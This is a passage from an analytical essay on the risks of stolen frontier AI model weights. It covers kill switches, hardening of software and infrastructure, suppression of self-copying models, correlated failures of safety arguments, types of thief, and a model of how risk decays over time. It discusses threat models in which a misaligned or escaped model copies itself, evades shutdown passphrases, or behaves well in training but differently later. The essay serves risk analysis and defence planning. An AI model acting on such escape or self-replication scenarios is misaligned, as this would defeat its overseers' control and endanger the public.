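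The break-in quickly led Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their models.

Such a switch is useful before a theft, because stopping a model within seconds could keep it from copying itself out of the company. Gruetzemacher recommends these automatic switches for accidents and compares them to the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. He doesn't rely on them against an AI that is working to defeat them.

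After a theft, the developer's off switch still works only on the developer's own machines, not on the thief's. The developer could train the model beforehand to stop working when it reads a secret passphrase, like the one Banerjee suggested for identifying stolen copies. But somebody would have to get the phrase to the stolen copy without knowing where it is, and the thief might train the model to ignore the phrase.

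A switch in the chips would reach further, because a thief needs chips to run the model. Gruetzemacher suggests a version of this for robots, which would stop working unless they regularly received coded permission from people. If AI chips worked this way, a thief would need permission too. But the switch wouldn't affect the millions of chips already in use, and a state that makes its own chips could leave it out.

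European officials ran into the same limit in an exercise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the first half, criminals were misusing a model called FlowGPT, and the officials could at least put pressure on the company that made it. They lost that leverage in the second half, when an equally capable model with open weights appeared. If a model is stolen, officials can still contact the company that made it, but the company can't do anything about the copy.

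### Protecting the targets

If defenders can't find the model, they can try to reduce what it can attack. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that blocking a superintelligence's attempts to do harm would work no matter who controlled it, including a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. It would also work no matter how many copies existed, so defenders wouldn't need to know the number.

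Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in 2025 that trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading is mostly futile, because the cost of reproducing them falls so fast. But there is usually a delay between the first model with a new capability and the point when almost anyone can get one. She calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to prepare.

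For hacking, the buffer has recently been about four to seven months, if AISI's measurements of how far open models trail the frontier are a fair guide. A theft eliminates the buffer for whoever holds the stolen model, while everyone else still has to wait for an open model. That is tolerable if neither the holder nor the model is likely to attack. Defenders can use the buffer only if they know it has begun, and they may not know this if the stolen model was never released.

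The amount of work defenders can do in four to seven months is growing quickly, at least for software. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. The best-known earlier example of such work, a proof for the operating system core seL4, took 20 person-years.

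This is probably the strongest evidence that hardening can keep up with a stolen model. If a proof has ruled out a flaw, even a more capable attacker can't exploit it. But each proof covers one property of one piece of software, sometimes only for inputs up to a certain size, and 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's code. Organisations also have to install the improved versions, and many are slow to do so.

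Proofs about code don't stop every kind of break-in either. The agents at Hugging Face used stolen passwords and keys as well as software flaws, and a system that works as designed will let in anyone with a valid key. Gruetzemacher would add physical barriers where the stakes are highest. He wants power stations to keep a manual emergency shutdown that nobody can disable over a network, and to require two people to restart the plant. He reasons that defenders don't have to outwit a superintelligent system if they can rely on limits that no intelligence can get around.

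He also wants stocks of food and medicine, partly because leaders would be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if their country could live through a week without networks. A model that took this into account would have less to gain from attacking.

### Eradication and suppression

The computer worm Conficker shows what success might look like even if some copies are never removed. It appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, mostly through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. Each infected computer calculated a new list of web addresses every day and checked them for instructions. Whoever controlled one of those addresses could command the whole network.

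In early 2009 a group of technology companies, security researchers and internet authorities worked out the lists of addresses in advance and began to register or block them. The worm's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250, spread over more than a hundred national domains. The group persuaded the organisations that ran those domains to cooperate, and largely kept the creators from using the network.

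Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten reported in 2015 that nearly a million computers still carried Conficker, six years after defenders had taken over its addresses and long after its creators had abandoned it. National cleanup campaigns had made no visible difference. The defenders suppressed the worm without eradicating it, but the remaining infections matter to few people today.

A stolen model that copies itself would be harder to suppress than Conficker, which could change its methods only when its creators wrote a new version. A capable model could look for another way to communicate the day it lost the first. But defenders could suppress the model without finding every copy, as long as they shut copies down faster than the copies can replace themselves.

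Suppose each running copy sets up a new one every 30 days (again, the figures are invented). If defenders shut down each copy after 20 days on average, it leaves two thirds of a successor, and 1,000 copies shrink to about 17 in ten generations. If defenders take 40 days, each copy leaves one and a third successors, and 1,000 copies grow to almost 18,000. Better detection shortens a copy's life, while making computers harder to break into and chips harder to rent lengthens the time it needs to set up another. Keeping the average below one successor per copy is a much more realistic aim than eradication, and improvements far short of perfect could achieve it.

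Suppression isn't always enough, though. If the copies commit fraud, 17 of them do far less damage than 1,000, and police forces can tolerate that as they tolerate other crime. But if any one copy could help somebody make a pathogen that kills millions, 17 may be nearly as bad as 1,000. Suppression also does little about a copy that isn't trying to spread, such as a single stolen model that a state keeps in a guarded building. Defenders would have to stop that copy's attacks one at a time.

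## Do the objections hold together, and for which thief?

The four objections look stronger together than separately. A stolen model might stay near the frontier, its holder might have enough hardware, he might fail to contain it, and the defenders might be too weak to stop it, but all four seem unlikely to follow from a single theft. Suppose each objection has a 20% chance of failing (an invented figure). If a catastrophe requires all four to fail, and they fail independently, its probability is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

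This figure is much too low. Even if one objection is right, a catastrophe may still happen, since a stolen model can fall behind newer ones quickly and still help somebody build a weapon in the first weeks after the theft. The objections also tend to fail together, because some of the things that would defeat one would also defeat others.

### Common causes

Safety engineers have the same problem. A power station may have two backup pumps in case one breaks, but if both came from the same factory, a single manufacturing fault can disable both. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, explain that such failures violate the assumption that parts fail independently, because the chance that one part fails depends on the state of the others.

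*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this to methods of aligning AI. Suppose a company uses ten methods that each fail 10% of the time, and needs only one of them to work. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail in the same circumstances, the chance is one in ten, and nine of the methods add no protection.

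The four objections are somewhere between these extremes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that circumstances are bad and each objection has a 70% chance of failing, and an 80% chance that they are good and each has a 7.5% chance of failing. Each objection still has a 20% chance of failing overall. But the probability that all four fail is now 0.2 × 0.7⁴ + 0.8 × 0.075⁴, or 4.8%, about thirty times the 0.16% it would be if they failed independently.

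One such bad circumstance is slow progress in AI development. If companies stop training more capable models, the stolen model stops falling behind, and defenders stop getting better tools than the thief has. A company that tightened its security after a theft might contribute to this slowdown and keep the stolen copy competitive for longer. To keep out foreign states, AI companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks and restrict what employees can see, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) points out that this could slow their work on new models.

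Another is that alignment turns out to be hard. The holder then can't recognise or remove the model's unintended aims, so he may fail to contain it even if he is careful, and the defenders' newer systems may be misaligned as well. Dung and Mai's analysis makes this joint failure look plausible. They compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three cheapest methods, which fit easily into the way companies train models today, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven methods could fail if models behave well in training but differently in new situations. Dung and Mai based these judgements on argument, not experiments, and call them exploratory. But companies have most reason to use the cheap methods, so they have probably trained the stolen model's successors in much the same way as the stolen model.

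If alignment is hard, progress at the frontier could also slow, because companies that can't show their models are safe have a reason to stop training stronger ones. Three of the objections would then weaken at the same time. The hardware objection would be largely unaffected, but it has little force if the thief is a state.

Some of these links help the defenders. A pause that keeps the stolen model competitive also gives researchers time to work on alignment and programmers time to fix software using the models they already have. The objections are therefore far from perfectly correlated, and nobody knows how close the true figure is to 4.8%.

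### Four kinds of thief

How well each objection holds also depends on who has the copy. The last column of this table assumes that the defenders' newer models are aligned, and it fails in every row if they aren't.

| Holder | The model falls behind | Hardware is scarce | The holder contains it | Defenders win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with large data centres | Partly holds, unless the state builds a successor | Fails, except for research on a large scale | Holds for secrecy, weak for restraint | Partly holds, but nobody can raid the state |
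| Criminal group | Mostly holds | Holds for large-scale use | Mostly fails, because the group may sell copies | Mostly holds |
| Anyone, after publication | Holds for hacking, weak for pathogens | Fails, because some holders have enough | Fails | Partly holds, and at least they know |
| Escaped model | Holds unless it improves itself | Holds at first | Fails | Holds best if they act early |

The hardware and containment objections rarely apply to the same thief. A state has the strongest reasons to keep the model secret, but it also has the most chips. Criminals and escaped models have few chips, but they have little reason to limit the number of copies.

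A state is probably also the thief that AI companies are least able to stop. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that this was well below what they would need against China.

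A state can slow the stolen model's decline by also stealing the company's research methods. These are in its code, its documents and its employees' heads, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. Banerjee thinks anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of these secrets too. If the company trained the model on internal documents, the thief might learn more of the secrets by asking it.

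The state could also distil the stolen model into its own, as American agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing with American models. A company can hinder distillation through its own service by showing less of the model's reasoning to customers it suspects, or by switching them to a weaker model without telling them, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) explains. Neither measure works against a state that runs the model itself, because its companies could train on as many outputs as their chips can produce.

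Some states lack large data centres. Banerjee gives Russia as an example of a country with too few GPUs to compete with OpenAI on price. Such a state would have similar reasons for secrecy but could do less with the model. It would probably be a less dangerous holder, unless it traded a copy for something it needed more.

A criminal group is weaker than a state in most respects. It makes money by outwitting banks, companies and their security software, all of which improve as newer models come out, so it suffers more when its own model falls behind. The police can also raid it. But the model loses value every month and copies cost almost nothing, so the group has good reason to sell several copies quickly. One buyer may be a state with the data centres the group lacks.

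Level 3 security is supposed to keep capable criminals out, and the two companies are at least close to it. But RAND notes that even if a single operation is unlikely to succeed, one of many may well succeed. If 50 groups each had an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%.

Once the model is published, it can no longer be contained. The hardware shortage no longer helps much either, because it now has to stop everyone who downloaded the model. If 10,000 people can run it, and each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, the total chance of a catastrophe is nearly 10% per year.

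On the other hand, defenders can also download a published model. They can test what it can attack and search it for hidden aims, whereas they may not know that a state has a secret copy. Having the model helps defenders most in protecting software. In biotechnology, Pilz and colleagues warn, attackers may have a great advantage even when defenders have better models, so publication is probably the worst of the four cases if the model can help someone make a pathogen.

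An escaped model has nobody to contain it and has to find its own hardware. A state might happen to steal a misaligned model, but a model that escapes by itself has beaten its developer's security, probably for reasons of its own. Defenders should therefore expect it to be more capable, and more willing to act against people, than a typical misaligned model.

A copy can also pass from one kind of holder to another. A state may guard the model well for two years before an employee publishes it. The objections that held for the state would then no longer apply.

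### How fast would the danger have to fade?

A simple calculation makes "permanent" more precise. It is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the numbers that go into it. Let h be the chance that the stolen copy causes a catastrophe in the first year, and multiply that chance by r for each year that follows. If h is 5% and r is 0.5, the yearly chances are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, each assuming that no catastrophe has happened yet. Added up over all future years, they come to h/(1 − r), which is 10% here. The total chance of a catastrophe is then about

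1 − exp(−h/(1 − r)),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The exponential is necessary because simply adding the yearly chances would overstate the total, as each one applies only if the earlier years passed safely.

The table gives the results when h is 5%. The last column shows how much danger is left after five years without a catastrophe.

| r | Total chance of a catastrophe | Chance remaining after five safe years |
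|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 10% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | about 18% | 5% |
| 0.9 | about 40% | 26% |
| 1 | certain in the end | certain in the end |

If r is 0.5, the copy survives but the danger is nearly over after five years. If r is 1, the danger is permanent, with a 40% chance of a catastrophe within ten years and 92% within fifty. If r is 0.9, the danger fades, but so slowly that people living through the first decade might not notice much difference.

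*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the same mathematics for the risk that technology destroys civilisation. Civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the yearly risks, added up over all time, come to a finite number. It isn't enough for them to approach zero. If the stolen copy's yearly chance were 5% in the first year, half that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum would grow without limit. The total chance would be 23% after a century and 31% after a thousand years, and would very slowly approach certainty.

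The danger might also level off above zero, perhaps because old copies remain on forgotten hard drives. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum about human extinction, points out that a risk of one in 10,000 per year leaves practically no chance of surviving another million years. That is far longer than anyone needs to plan for a stolen file, but a small lasting risk already matters within a century. If the yearly chance starts at 5% and halves every year but never falls below 0.1%, the total over a hundred years is about 17.5%, compared with 10% if it kept halving.

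### What keeps the danger from fading

Suppose the yearly chance halves as before, but after the second year companies pause work at the frontier, which stops the decline for three years. The chance stays at 2.5% for those three extra years, so the sum of the yearly chances rises from 10% to 17.5% and the total chance of a catastrophe from about 10% to about 16%. The same pause after the first year would raise the total to 22%, while after the fifth year it would add less than one percentage point. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* makes the general point that reducing an ongoing risk early does more good than reducing it by the same amount later.

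A further leak could do as much harm as the halt. If somebody published the model at the end of the second year, and this returned the yearly chance to 5% before it halved again, the total would also be about 16%.

None of this shows that AI companies should race to make the stolen copy obsolete. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. But they say this part of their argument applies only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. In one of their examples, safety improves at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. The figures for the stolen copy also leave out any danger from the new models that companies would train during the race.

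Cheaper hardware also counteracts the decline. Suppose better defences halve the danger each year, but falling costs let 1.5 times as many people run the model each year as the year before. If the danger grows in proportion to their number, r is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the total chance rises from about 10% to about 18%. If the number of people doubled every year, r would be 1 and the yearly danger would stay constant.

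A factor of 1.5 is a little high by past standards. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in GPUs doubled about every two years, or a factor of 1.4 per year. GPU rents rose in 2026. Falling costs matter much more once the model is published than when a single state has it, because a state with large data centres can already run it.

Limits on chips can slow this growth in the number of users, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that they may only affect who gets a capability and when.

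All of this is harder to predict because the factors that determine r share causes. If they were independent, high values of some would often offset low values of others, and r would usually end up near its average. If a slow frontier both keeps the copy competitive and holds back the defenders, very high and very low values of r become more likely. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The total chance is then the average of 10% and 40%, or nearly a quarter, whereas using the average r of 0.7 would give only 15%. An estimate based only on the most typical case will therefore be too low.

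### What the calculation leaves out

The totals are too high in one respect, because the calculation counts all the danger from the stolen copy, including danger the world would have faced anyway once open models caught up.

They may be too low for an escaped model, or for a thief who uses the model to build better ones, because the danger could rise before it falls, as Clymer and colleagues fear. Suppose the yearly chance starts at 1%, doubles each year for three years to reach 8%, and then halves each year. The total chance over all years is about 21%. Someone who saw the 1% and assumed it would halve every year from the start would have expected a total of 2%.

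The calculation also assumes that each year's danger doesn't depend on what happened the year before. But an attack that falls short of a catastrophe might shut down hospitals or laboratories and leave people less able to deal with the next one. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* cites ecological research finding that bad years are more likely to wipe out a species when they cluster, because the population has no time to recover. Small attacks could also do some good by persuading governments to spend money on defence.

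The most important omission is what happens after the danger has passed. In the same analysis, ongoing risks are separate from "transition risks", which strike once. A theft could bring both. Suppose that, apart from anything the copy does, there is an 8% chance that the theft sets off a race in which some company loses control of a newer model. Even if r is 0.5, the chance of avoiding both disasters is about 0.905 × 0.92, or 83%, so the total chance of disaster is 17% instead of 10%. The 8% does not shrink if the stolen copy becomes obsolete sooner.

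The copy itself can also do lasting harm before it stops being dangerous. If it became harmless after one year (r = 0), the total chance of a catastrophe would still be about 5%, half the chance when r is 0.5.
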